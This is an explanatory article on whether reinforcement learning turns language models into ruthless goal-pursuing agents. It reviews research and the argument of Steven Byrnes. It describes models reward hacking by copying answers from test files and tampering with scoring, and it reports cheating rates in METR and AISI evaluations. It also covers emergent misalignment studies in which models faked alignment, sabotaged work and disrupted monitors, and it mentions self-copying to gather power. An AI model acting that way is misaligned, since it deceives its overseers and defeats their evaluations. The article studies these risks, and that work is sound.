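# Does reinforcement learning turn language models into ruthless goal-pursuing agents?

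## Predicting text and being trained on results

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers adjust the network so that it answers questions, follows instructions and completes tasks. One post-training method is reinforcement learning, which means letting the model act, scoring what it does, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, whose post-training included large-scale reinforcement learning, and other developers soon released models trained this way.

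Each stage suggests a different picture of the finished model. Predicting text suggests a simulator, which continues text the way its training data would and plays characters without having goals of its own. Training on results suggests a consequentialist agent, which chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a future kind of AI to be a ruthless agent of this sort. He uses "ruthless" informally to describe pursuing an objective by any means available, with no regard for people except as means or obstacles. The question is whether training on results is already turning language models from simulators into agents like that.

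### Pretraining and its blind spot

Take a document made of tokens x_1, x_2 and so on. Pretraining adjusts the network to lower this loss:

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_<t stands for all the tokens before position t, and p is the probability that the network assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) puts the common training methods into one notation, in which every pretraining token has a weight of 1, so a token from a good proof counts as much as one from a spam comment.

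The earlier tokens, those behind the bar, matter most for the simulator picture. They come from the document, not the network, so the network's prediction at position 40 cannot change the token at position 41.

The pseudonymous writer janus built a theory on this fact in *Simulators* (2022). During pretraining the network produces no text of its own, so nobody evaluates what its output leads to. Training judges each prediction directly, or "deontologically", as janus put it. The now common term "consequence-blind" comes from a 2023 essay, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*. A comment on that essay gives an example. Suppose that in the training data a 0 is always followed by another 0, while a 1 is followed by something hard to predict. A system that could write the text itself and aimed to keep its total error low would write 0s. Pretraining doesn't encourage this, because the next symbol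 comes from the data regardless of what the network predicted.

A network trained to predict text has no incentive to steer the text to come, but it does prepare for it. Predicting a strong chess player's next move requires some thought about the moves after it. The network also prepares for later tokens while it processes earlier ones. When it reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". Levine and co-authors (2024) tested for such preparation by training models in which errors on later tokens could not adjust the computation done at earlier ones. On an artificial task, they found clear evidence that ordinary training makes a network compute things that are useless for the current token but useful for later ones.

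The 2023 essay acknowledges two gaps in this argument. First, once the training text includes the output of language models, the data are no longer fully independent of the model's own behaviour. Second, a network trained on an objective that ignores consequences may still take them into account, because training determines how well the network predicts but not how it does so.

### Characters with goals

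A simulator can still produce goal-directed text. *Simulators* gives the example of a prompt that casts the model as a desperate smuggler with radioactive cargo and several borders to cross. In the continuation, the smuggler works out whom to contact and whom to bribe, because that is how such a text would go on. janus compares the network to the laws of physics and the smuggler to a creature living under them. On this view, only the smuggler has plans and desires, and these disappear with the smuggler when the scene changes. The network would just as readily generate a border guard who foils the plan.

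The output can still be harmful, because a character's plan has real effects when the model carries it out through tools, whether or not anything behind the character cares about those effects.

The current form of this picture is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe in *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic. A persona is a character that a language model plays in a given context. On their account, pretraining teaches the network a huge repertoire of personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. One can then predict what the trained model will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

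When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it didn't write a poem. It continued the line as though it were part of a programmer's notebook file, much as a purely pretrained model might. Another experiment fits less comfortably with this picture, because the Assistant's preferences affected how the model continued a user's message. The message offers a harmless task on heads and a plan to poison a city's water on tails, and breaks off just before the result of the coin flip. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the pretrained version of the same model mostly stayed near even odds.

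Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of a model's agency sits in its personas. They describe a middle case in which a developer trains for user engagement and the network learns a simple mechanism that selects whichever persona keeps people talking. The whole system then pursues engagement, even though no persona has that aim. They expect a massive increase in post-training to create more scope for agency outside the personas. They also report that their persona-based account did not become a noticeably worse guide to model behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

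### Training on results

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1. On a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% with one try at each. o1's performance kept rising with more reinforcement learning. The announcement gave few details of the method, and the fullest early account came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

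The general method is outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model receives a task x and writes a whole attempt y, reasoning included. A grader, meaning whatever assigns the score, gives the attempt a single number R(y). Training then raises the expected score:

J = E[R(y)], with y sampled from the model itself

The network cannot adjust R directly, since a test either passes or fails. It can adjust how probable each attempt is. A standard identity, ∇p = p ∇log p, turns the slope of J into something that a computer can estimate from samples:

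∇J = E[ R(y) · Σ ∇log p(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

This is the policy gradient. Each term in the sum is the log-probability of a token given the tokens before it, which pretraining also increases. But here the model wrote the text, and each token is weighted by the score of the whole attempt instead of a constant 1.

In practice, developers first subtract an average score, which makes the estimate of the slope less noisy without changing its expected value. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and weighted each attempt by (R − mean) / (standard deviation), calculated over the 16. Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. An experimental model called R1-Zero, trained this way with no human demonstrations of reasoning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same kind of exam. The method also penalised drift from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek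 set the penalty low and replaced the copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty only weakly held the model to the original simulator.

### One coding task, trained both ways

Suppose the task is a function that returns the median of a list.

In pretraining, the median function appears in code that somebody wrote. The programmer sorted the list, and the network gave the token `sorted` a probability of 0.6. The loss on that token is 0.51, and training raises the probability slightly. If the programmer forgot that a list of even length has two middle values, training also raises the probability of the faulty line, because nobody runs the code to check it.

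In outcome-based training, the model gets a description of the function and access to a folder that also contains the test file. It writes 16 attempts, and a computer runs each against the tests. If four pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token in a passing attempt, including those in a pointless detour, then gets a weight of about +1.73, and every token in a failing attempt gets about −0.58.

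Now suppose that three of the four compute medians, while the last opens the test file, copies out the expected answers and returns those. It gets +1.73 like the others. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Training reinforces opening the file because that step made it possible to return the expected answers two hundred tokens later, not because it had any merit as text. Pretraining has no way to credit a step for its later results.

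### Who does the scoring

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with an automatic check such as software tests or an answer key. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model judges the answers.

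Developers combine automatic checks with learned reward models. DeepSeek scored mathematics and code by rule, and scored general helpfulness with a reward model trained on an earlier DeepSeek model's judgments. It did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. Automatic checks can be exploited too, as the median example shows, and OpenAI mentioned "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its o1 announcement.

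### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes worries most about a kind of system that does not exist yet. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he calls it brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that uses the learning methods he attributes to human brains, not a scanned brain. He classes it as actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning, closer to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, than to any language model.

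In such a system, a world model predicts what would happen next, an actor proposes actions, and a critic estimates how much reward would follow. The system plans by trying out a proposed action in the world model and keeping it if the critic's estimate is high. The system then uses the actual reward to correct the critic and the actor.

Such a system does not imitate by default. Pretraining a language model on text where the next letter is "a" makes it more likely to output "a" there. Byrnes thinks nothing similar happens in a brain, where watching somebody act only improves one's predictions. People copy each other because they want to. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, and less likely after seeing a person they despise do it.

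| | Brain-like AGI | Reasoning model such as o1 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of skill | Reward, past and present | Human text first, then reward |
| Imitation | Only when copying serves something it wants | Built in by pretraining |
| Planning | Tries plans in a learned world model | Happens inside one network or in its written reasoning |
| Critic | Rates plans while the system acts | At most an aid during training; DeepSeek's recipe has none |
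| Learning | Continues throughout its life | Largely stops at release, apart from what the current context holds |
| Reward | A function written in code, always running | A score for each attempt at a set task |

The clearest overlap is that reward shapes both systems. How much that matters depends on how far reward has replaced human text as the source of the model's behaviour. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that imitation explained about 99% of the competent behaviour of current language models, but added that this might stop being true if reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) grew enough.

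### Four meanings of "consequentialist"

Marks and colleagues treat consequentialist behaviour as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. In arguments over reinforcement learning, people often use "consequentialist" to mean less than this, and sometimes more. The median task helps distinguish these meanings.

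Every model that has gone through RLVR has been selected by results, which is a fact about its history. A rewarded habit is a disposition. For example, a model opens the test file at the start of each coding job because attempts that began this way used to score well, and it keeps doing so even where the file doesn't help. To pursue reward flexibly within a task, a model must work out what the particular grader will accept and find a way to supply it, perhaps one that no training attempt ever contained, and it must change its behaviour if the grader changes. A model with a goal that outlasts the task would accept a worse median function today for the sake of something later, such as escaping retraining.

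Selecting a model's outputs by their results does not necessarily give the model a new habit. At a 2024 programming olympiad, OpenAI's system generated many candidate programs per problem and submitted the 50 that did best on tests and a learned score. Choosing submissions this way earned 213 points, against an estimated 156 for choosing at random, and did not change the network that wrote the programs.

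Even when selection changes the network, it does not necessarily produce flexible pursuit of goals. One method in the survey by Wang and colleagues samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with the ordinary prediction loss. If the answers come from the current model and the score is 1 or 0, this is the policy gradient above without the averaging, up to a scaling for length. A step of training on results can therefore be a step of text prediction on filtered documents, and a model that faithfully simulated "attempts that passed" would do very well at it. The argument weakens as training continues, because each round filters text from a model that earlier rounds have already changed, and DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps.

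Goals that outlast the task are a further step. R(y) depends on one attempt, and the next attempt starts afresh, so no token gets credit for its effects on a later job. This kind of training therefore doesn't directly push a model to give up score now for advantage later. It doesn't reliably push against lasting goals either, because a model that wrote a correct median function in order to stay in use would get the same +1.73 as one that just wrote the function. A brain-like AGI would be directly pushed to give up reward now for advantage later, because its reward continues through one life and what it does in one job can increase its reward in the next.

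## Steven Byrnes's argument that training on results makes AI ruthless

Byrnes thinks that today's language models are mostly nice. His warning concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He made the case in *Foom & Doom 2*, restated it in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), and defended it in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*. The argument has four premises:

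1. An AI that does impressive things gets its ability either from imitating people or from consequentialism.
2. Today's language models get almost all their ability from imitation, and their niceness comes with it.
3. Training that selects for competence makes ruthless behaviour more common.
4. Going far beyond human knowledge requires selection by results, which gradually dilutes the niceness that imitation supplied.

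Byrnes concludes that ASI will be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He expects ASI to come from brain-like AGI, but thinks the conclusion would also hold if ASI came from language models.

### Imitation or consequentialism

Suppose an AI runs an innovative company for years. Random actions would almost never achieve that, so the AI must have some way to find effective actions. Byrnes knows of only two ways that work in practice. The AI can predict what a skilled person would do and do it, or it can search for actions that achieve an objective.

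Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search for any available means to achieve their objective. Researchers often saw this before language models dominated the field. For example, one program learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes argues that such algorithms also turn mild aims into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the chance that the human is happy, perhaps by drugging them, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

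The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. The smuggler in *Simulators* plans because a smuggler in a story would plan, so a model that imitates a planner is already doing some planning. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that adding reinforcement learning to a language model might produce a consequentialist with human-like goals. Byrnes's own example of powerful consequentialism, the human brain, is not usually ruthless, which he attributes to the social instincts that evolution gave people.

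The premise is therefore most plausible in the weaker form that consequentialism produces ruthlessness unless something else shapes the system's goals. In a brain-like AGI, that would have to be a reward function that nobody yet knows how to write. A language model starts with the character it learned from human text, and the rest of the argument is about whether that character would last.

### How much ability comes from imitation

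Byrnes supports his claim about today's models with an invented example, the chance that a model produces a correct proof of a difficult theorem. One can measure each stage of training in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability:

bits = log₂(probability after / probability before)

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 10⁻⁵⁰ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
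| Human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. Byrnes says 99%, but his footnote to that figure only cites this example, and he gives no calculation that produces 99%.

The exact percentage means little, because it depends on the length of the proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained network gives any particular string of ten tokens a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰. For a particular proof of 300 tokens, the probability would be about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. Pretraining's share would then be 99.8%, even though reinforcement learning had contributed as much as before.

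For measurements, Byrnes cites *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared pretrained ("base") models with versions trained by RLVR, mostly on mathematics. Each model got many attempts at every problem and was scored by pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at 128 attempts. During one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

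Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

Byrnes told Shapira that if a base model needs about a thousand attempts to find what the trained model finds in one, reinforcement learning has added about ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024). He compared this with hundreds or thousands of bits from pretraining. He also warned that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best current methods.

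He cites two other papers with similar findings. Karan and Du (2025) reported that a sampling method favouring text to which the base model already assigns high probability scored nearly as well as reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark, without further training. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use steps, such as backtracking, that the base model could already perform.

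The sampling result has not held up on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the method on three base models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). On the easier benchmark, it added 2 to 4 percentage points but remained roughly 8 to 12 points behind reinforcement learning. It gave no consistent gain on the exam OpenAI used to announce o1.

Zhang and colleagues also had a base model write solutions, but replaced its preferred next token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Training had changed the preferred token in only a few places, and each change altered the text that followed.

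### Can reinforcement learning add new abilities?

One reason to expect reinforcement learning to add little is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. If all 16 attempts fail, each has the average score, so each gets a weight of zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and argues that training needs some outside structure to overcome the problem.

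*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can still build something new from parts that already work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 60% of the time.

The clearest demonstration is in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. On hard problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the length limit. The model learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Before reinforcement learning,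 it had solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried training on only the successful attempts, using the ordinary prediction loss. The model improved faster at first than with reinforcement learning, but then stalled because it also copied the invalid steps in those attempts. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures, so it discouraged steps that were more common in failures. Describing reinforcement learning as text prediction on filtered documents leaves out this effect.

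They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. The model even applied one kind of shortcut that its training had neither demonstrated nor required. But these tasks were artificial and designed to require shortcuts.

Evidence from more natural tasks is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions that required one search after another. With 64 attempts at each of 100 questions, the trained model solved five that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could solve, a difference small enough to be chance. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a base model given 64 attempts solved all 29 problems that reinforcement learning appeared to have fixed. But in the same paper, accuracy rose from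 30% to 41% when training continued for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

Byrnes's claim thus fits most of the published experiments on mathematics, which used fairly small models and short training runs. None of these experiments examined the leading companies' models, so the claim is less certain for them.

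Even if he is right about ability, training that adds little to a model's ability can still change its disposition a lot. Five bits multiply the odds of an action by 32, which is enough to take a model from tampering with a test file about 3% of the time to doing so about half the time. The 156 bits from pretraining don't offset this, because they went into producing competent code, and the model needs them to write either an honest program or a dishonest one.

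### The pie charts and the exchange rate

Byrnes uses three pie charts in *Foom & Doom 2* to illustrate how training affects character. The charts are sketches and contain no measured data. Green stands for nice behaviour that stays nice, red for nice behaviour that would turn to betrayal if the AI had the opportunity, and blue for incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour.

After pretraining, there is plenty of blue and much more green than red, because people who act nicely in human text usually aren't hiding a plot. Training on human feedback removes most of the blue but doesn't change the ratio of red to green, since the two look alike to whoever does the scoring. RLVR then rewards any way of succeeding that the check accepts, and Byrnes draws red growing while the other two colours shrink. He bases this partly on his general argument about consequentialism and partly on users' reports that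 reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones.

He calls the trade an exchange rate, in which developers get more competence in return for a higher ratio of red to green. Better training tasks should make that increase smaller. He told Shapira that the companies had largely learned to limit the damage after early models such as OpenAI's o3. But he doubts that the increase can fall to zero, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. For instance, a model might do better at its task by secretly copying itself across the internet and gathering power.

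Training makes ruthless behaviour more common when that behaviour succeeds more often than honest behaviour. Suppose a model tampers with the tests in 10% of its attempts, and tampering succeeds 90% of the time. On a hard task, where honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, half of the successful attempts involve tampering, so training strongly encourages it. On an easy task, where honest attempts also succeed 90% of the time, 10% of the successful attempts involve tampering, the same share as among all attempts, so training doesn't favour it.

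In the letter-rewriting experiment, selection by results favoured valid work. The reward depended only on the format and the final letter, so an answer with invalid steps could still have earned it, but reinforcement learning kept such steps rare.

Reward constrains a model's motives even less than its actions. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a nice model and one that only pretends to be nice can earn the same reward. The model's character can therefore drift during training, especially now that reinforcement learning for the leading reasoning models uses about as much computation as pretraining, or more. Developers can also influence which motives the model learns. One of the essay's proposals is to mix training in the Assistant's character into the training for reasoning, though it acknowledges that this may fail if the character makes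 reward harder to earn.

Others who share Byrnes's worry name three things that should determine how quickly training turns the simulator into a consequentialist agent. The first is the share of computation spent on reinforcement learning instead of prediction. The second is the length of the tasks, because in a long task an action's value depends more on what it makes possible later. Extra resources could help a model run a company for a year, for example, but copying itself across the internet would not help it write a median function. The third is how much general problem-solving the tasks require, since a habit of weighing consequences is more likely to spread if many kinds of task reward it.

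The same people expect the danger to appear only after some delay, because pretraining shapes the network first and a model rarely scores lower in mathematics for not wanting to harm anybody. Byrnes adds that the amount of computation spent on reinforcement learning overstates its influence, since a long attempt may yield only a single pass or fail, whereas pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token.

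### The sealed box

Byrnes's claim about going beyond human knowledge rests on a thought experiment. Since 30,000 BC, people have invented writing, mathematics, science and industry without training data from outside humanity. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world to explore, then opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have made comparable progress.

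He thinks current language models could not. They might keep their discoveries as notes in the context window, but he expects them to struggle with centuries of interlocking ideas that are absent from their weights. One reader replied that clever people who forgot everything after an hour might still manage with good enough notes. Byrnes asked the reader to imagine such people trying to invent linear algebra. Each newcomer would need far more than an hour to learn the existing concepts, so nobody would add to them.

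The alternative is to keep updating the weights. This requires some way to decide which new ideas to keep, and there is no human text to learn from about a field that doesn't exist yet. If the models keep whatever seems right, Byrnes expects errors to build up until the system goes astray. If they keep what works, the selection is consequentialist, and over the centuries its effects would replace more and more of what pretraining had supplied, including niceness.

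This argument is conditional, because it concerns a system that Byrnes doesn't think anyone can build from language models. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought that developers might build one and keep it nice by continuing character training alongside the other updates. The commenter added that the model could check new ideas against its existing values, much as people do when they interpret experience. It would then be consequentialist in a human-like way, like a good scientist who pursues ambitious goals but refuses to do anything very dangerous. The commenter thought the character was more than 50% likely to survive, but was less confident about ASI.

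Byrnes answered that character training depends on human text too. Training a model to describe itself as honest makes it more honest because people who call themselves honest usually are. If everyone who promised honesty in the training data went on to lie, the same method would produce a liar. He sees less reason to expect the method to work as the weights move away from pretraining. A separate judge model with fixed weights wouldn't solve the problem either. Strong training would teach the model to fool the judge, and weak training would eventually let it drift too far for the judge to correct.

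The exchange leaves open what the selection acts on. A proof checker can select which theorems to keep, but it accepts or rejects the same proofs whether the mathematician is kind or ruthless. Niceness would disappear only if the updates that store new knowledge damaged character as a side effect, or if ruthlessness helped the models succeed. The side effect is plausible because the same weights hold both knowledge and character, but continued character training might repair the damage. Whether ruthlessness helps depends on how the box works. It might help if the models competed for computing time.

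### What would test the claim

Byrnes told Shapira that language models solve new olympiad problems because they have seen tens of thousands of published ones and because a limited number of techniques is enough. Their success at hard mathematics therefore does not show whether they can go far beyond human knowledge.

Solving a famous open problem would be more impressive, but it would still be less than the sealed box demands if people had posed the problem and built the field around it. Mathematics also has an unusually clear test of success. Byrnes allows that a model might invent a major concept when existing knowledge is already close to it. He doubts that models could then spend months working with that concept, build a new field on it, and build another field on that one, all without human help.

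Even if models managed all this, researchers could not tell from the discoveries alone whether open-ended discovery makes a model ruthless. To test that, they would need to let models keep learning from their own discoveries for a long time and measure the models' character repeatedly along the way.

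## Cheating by reasoning models, and whether it spreads to their character

Byrnes's claim that training on results makes ruthless behaviour more common is easiest to check by looking at cheating on automatically scored tasks. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR detected this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, in about 1% of o3's attempts. The rate varied widely by task. On a task to speed up a graphics-chip computation, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

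The instructions mattered too. In a one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, o3 cheated in all ten runs of another METR task. Clearer instructions didn't help, but with a line threatening disqualification for cheating, o3 cheated in three runs out of ten.

### A measurement that cheating spoiled

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

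METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which measures how hard a task it can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each of its hundred-odd software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do them. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The model itself usually finishes much faster than a person would.

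For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended on what METR did with the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and it considers any reading above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The size of the gap is still informative, because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. The model must therefore have cheated in every run of those tasks that METR had. Training would produce this pattern if it had rewarded cheating mainly on hard problems, but METR cannot tell from its tests whether it did.

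Because of the gap, METR also couldn't determine from these runs whether the model can do a day and a half of skilled work or nearly seven weeks of it. It had to rely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

Results from a different set of tasks are less dramatic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs exercises in which a model must break into a simulated computer system within set rules. Every model examined in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* sometimes broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The rate for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol was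 12.6%. These are minimum figures, because the automated monitor may miss some cases. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

To find out whether reinforcement learning causes the cheating, researchers have to compare the same model before and after that training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner made this comparison for four pairs of open models in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. For instance, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and a customer-service agent can protect its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers.

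In all four pairs, the model cheated 32% to 170% more after reinforcement learning. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, cheating quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the others.

Some of this increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat. But ability doesn't explain much in the simplest settings, such as a multiple-choice question where the model can cheat just by picking the answer it knows is wrong but high-scoring.

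### Was the cheating itself rewarded?

In 2025, Byrnes objected to people calling o3's lies and cheating "reward hacking". The examples came from people using the finished model, when nothing was scoring it. The behavior could have arisen in either of two ways.

OpenAI's graders might have accepted some dishonest answers during training, in which case the model would have learned to cheat because cheating scored well. Or the graders might have been impossible to fool, so that only honest work earned a reward. Even then, training could have pushed the model towards getting results by any means, and that tendency could have turned into lying once the model was given tasks where lying worked. Byrnes said that nobody outside the company knew which had happened.

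Better graders would fix the first problem but not the second. The second would support Byrnes's larger argument more strongly, because ruthlessness would come from selecting for competence rather than from a scoring mistake.

Anthropic attributed some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing code just to pass the tests to reward hacking during its training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the models they studied either cheated in similar ways during training or generalised from innocent reasoning, but they could not tell which. The 43% rise outside coding is evidence of some generalisation, since the models trained heavily on mathematics and code, but some of them also trained on broader tasks with learned reward models.

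To separate the two, researchers need to control what the training rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes while their ordinary task scores stayed the same or improved. In those cases, a developer watching only the scores would have seen nothing wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

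Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it broadly harmful or malicious, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) extended their earlier work on this effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. In the original experiment, they trained GPT-4o to imitate insecure answers to 6,000 coding requests, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

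That result came from imitation, but reinforcement learning can produce it too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad answers in one area at a time, such as law or car maintenance. In many of these areas, the training made the model misaligned well beyond the topic. The grader supplied only a score, with no malicious text to copy, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on something already in the model.

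Their other results suggest that this was a persona. The retrained models sometimes mentioned a new persona in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy". Inside GPT-4o, the researchers found a direction in the network's activity that they labelled a "toxic persona". Adding this direction to the normal model produced misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Training on 200 harmless examples undid the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

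If post-training selects a persona, a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the network starts with 99% of its weight on a helpful character, who gives dangerous advice 1% of the time, and 1% on a malicious one, who gives it 90% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the weight on the malicious character after one piece of dangerous advice:

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 48%

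After two pieces of evidence, it is 99%. Cheating on software tests should be weaker evidence of malice, because a programmer who takes shortcuts but means no harm would also cheat. If such programmers start out 20 times as likely as villains and cheat just as often, they remain 20 times as likely no matter how much cheating the training rewards.

Wang and colleagues' results on cheating fit that prediction fairly well. Reward hacking on real coding tasks led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment.

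### Three attempts to turn a cheat into a villain

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a much stronger effect in 2025. They used coding tasks from the company's real training and left open three known ways to cheat. They told the model about the cheats either in its instructions or by first training it on invented articles, blog posts and papers that discussed them. Reinforcement learning then taught the model to use them.

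The model then misbehaved on six tests unrelated to the training tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. Preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting each reduced the problem. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting, so that cheating no longer implies a disobedient character.

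Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models: two sizes of Olmo 3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b and 120b. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing the cheats and used programming-contest problems as the tasks. They also made the scoring stricter, because the original tests had counted some gibberish and confusion from smaller models as misalignment.

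Cheating was easy to produce, but neither GPT-OSS model learned it from the documents alone. Misalignment was less consistent. The table lists all the document runs that learned to cheat and some of the most misaligned among the runs that used instructions. Its last two columns show the tests whose results changed most.

| Model | How it learned of the cheats | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
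|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20b | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest average, 12.8%, comes almost entirely from one test. Some of it may not come from cheating, since a version of Olmo 7B given the same training with the loopholes closed also became slightly more misaligned. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help.

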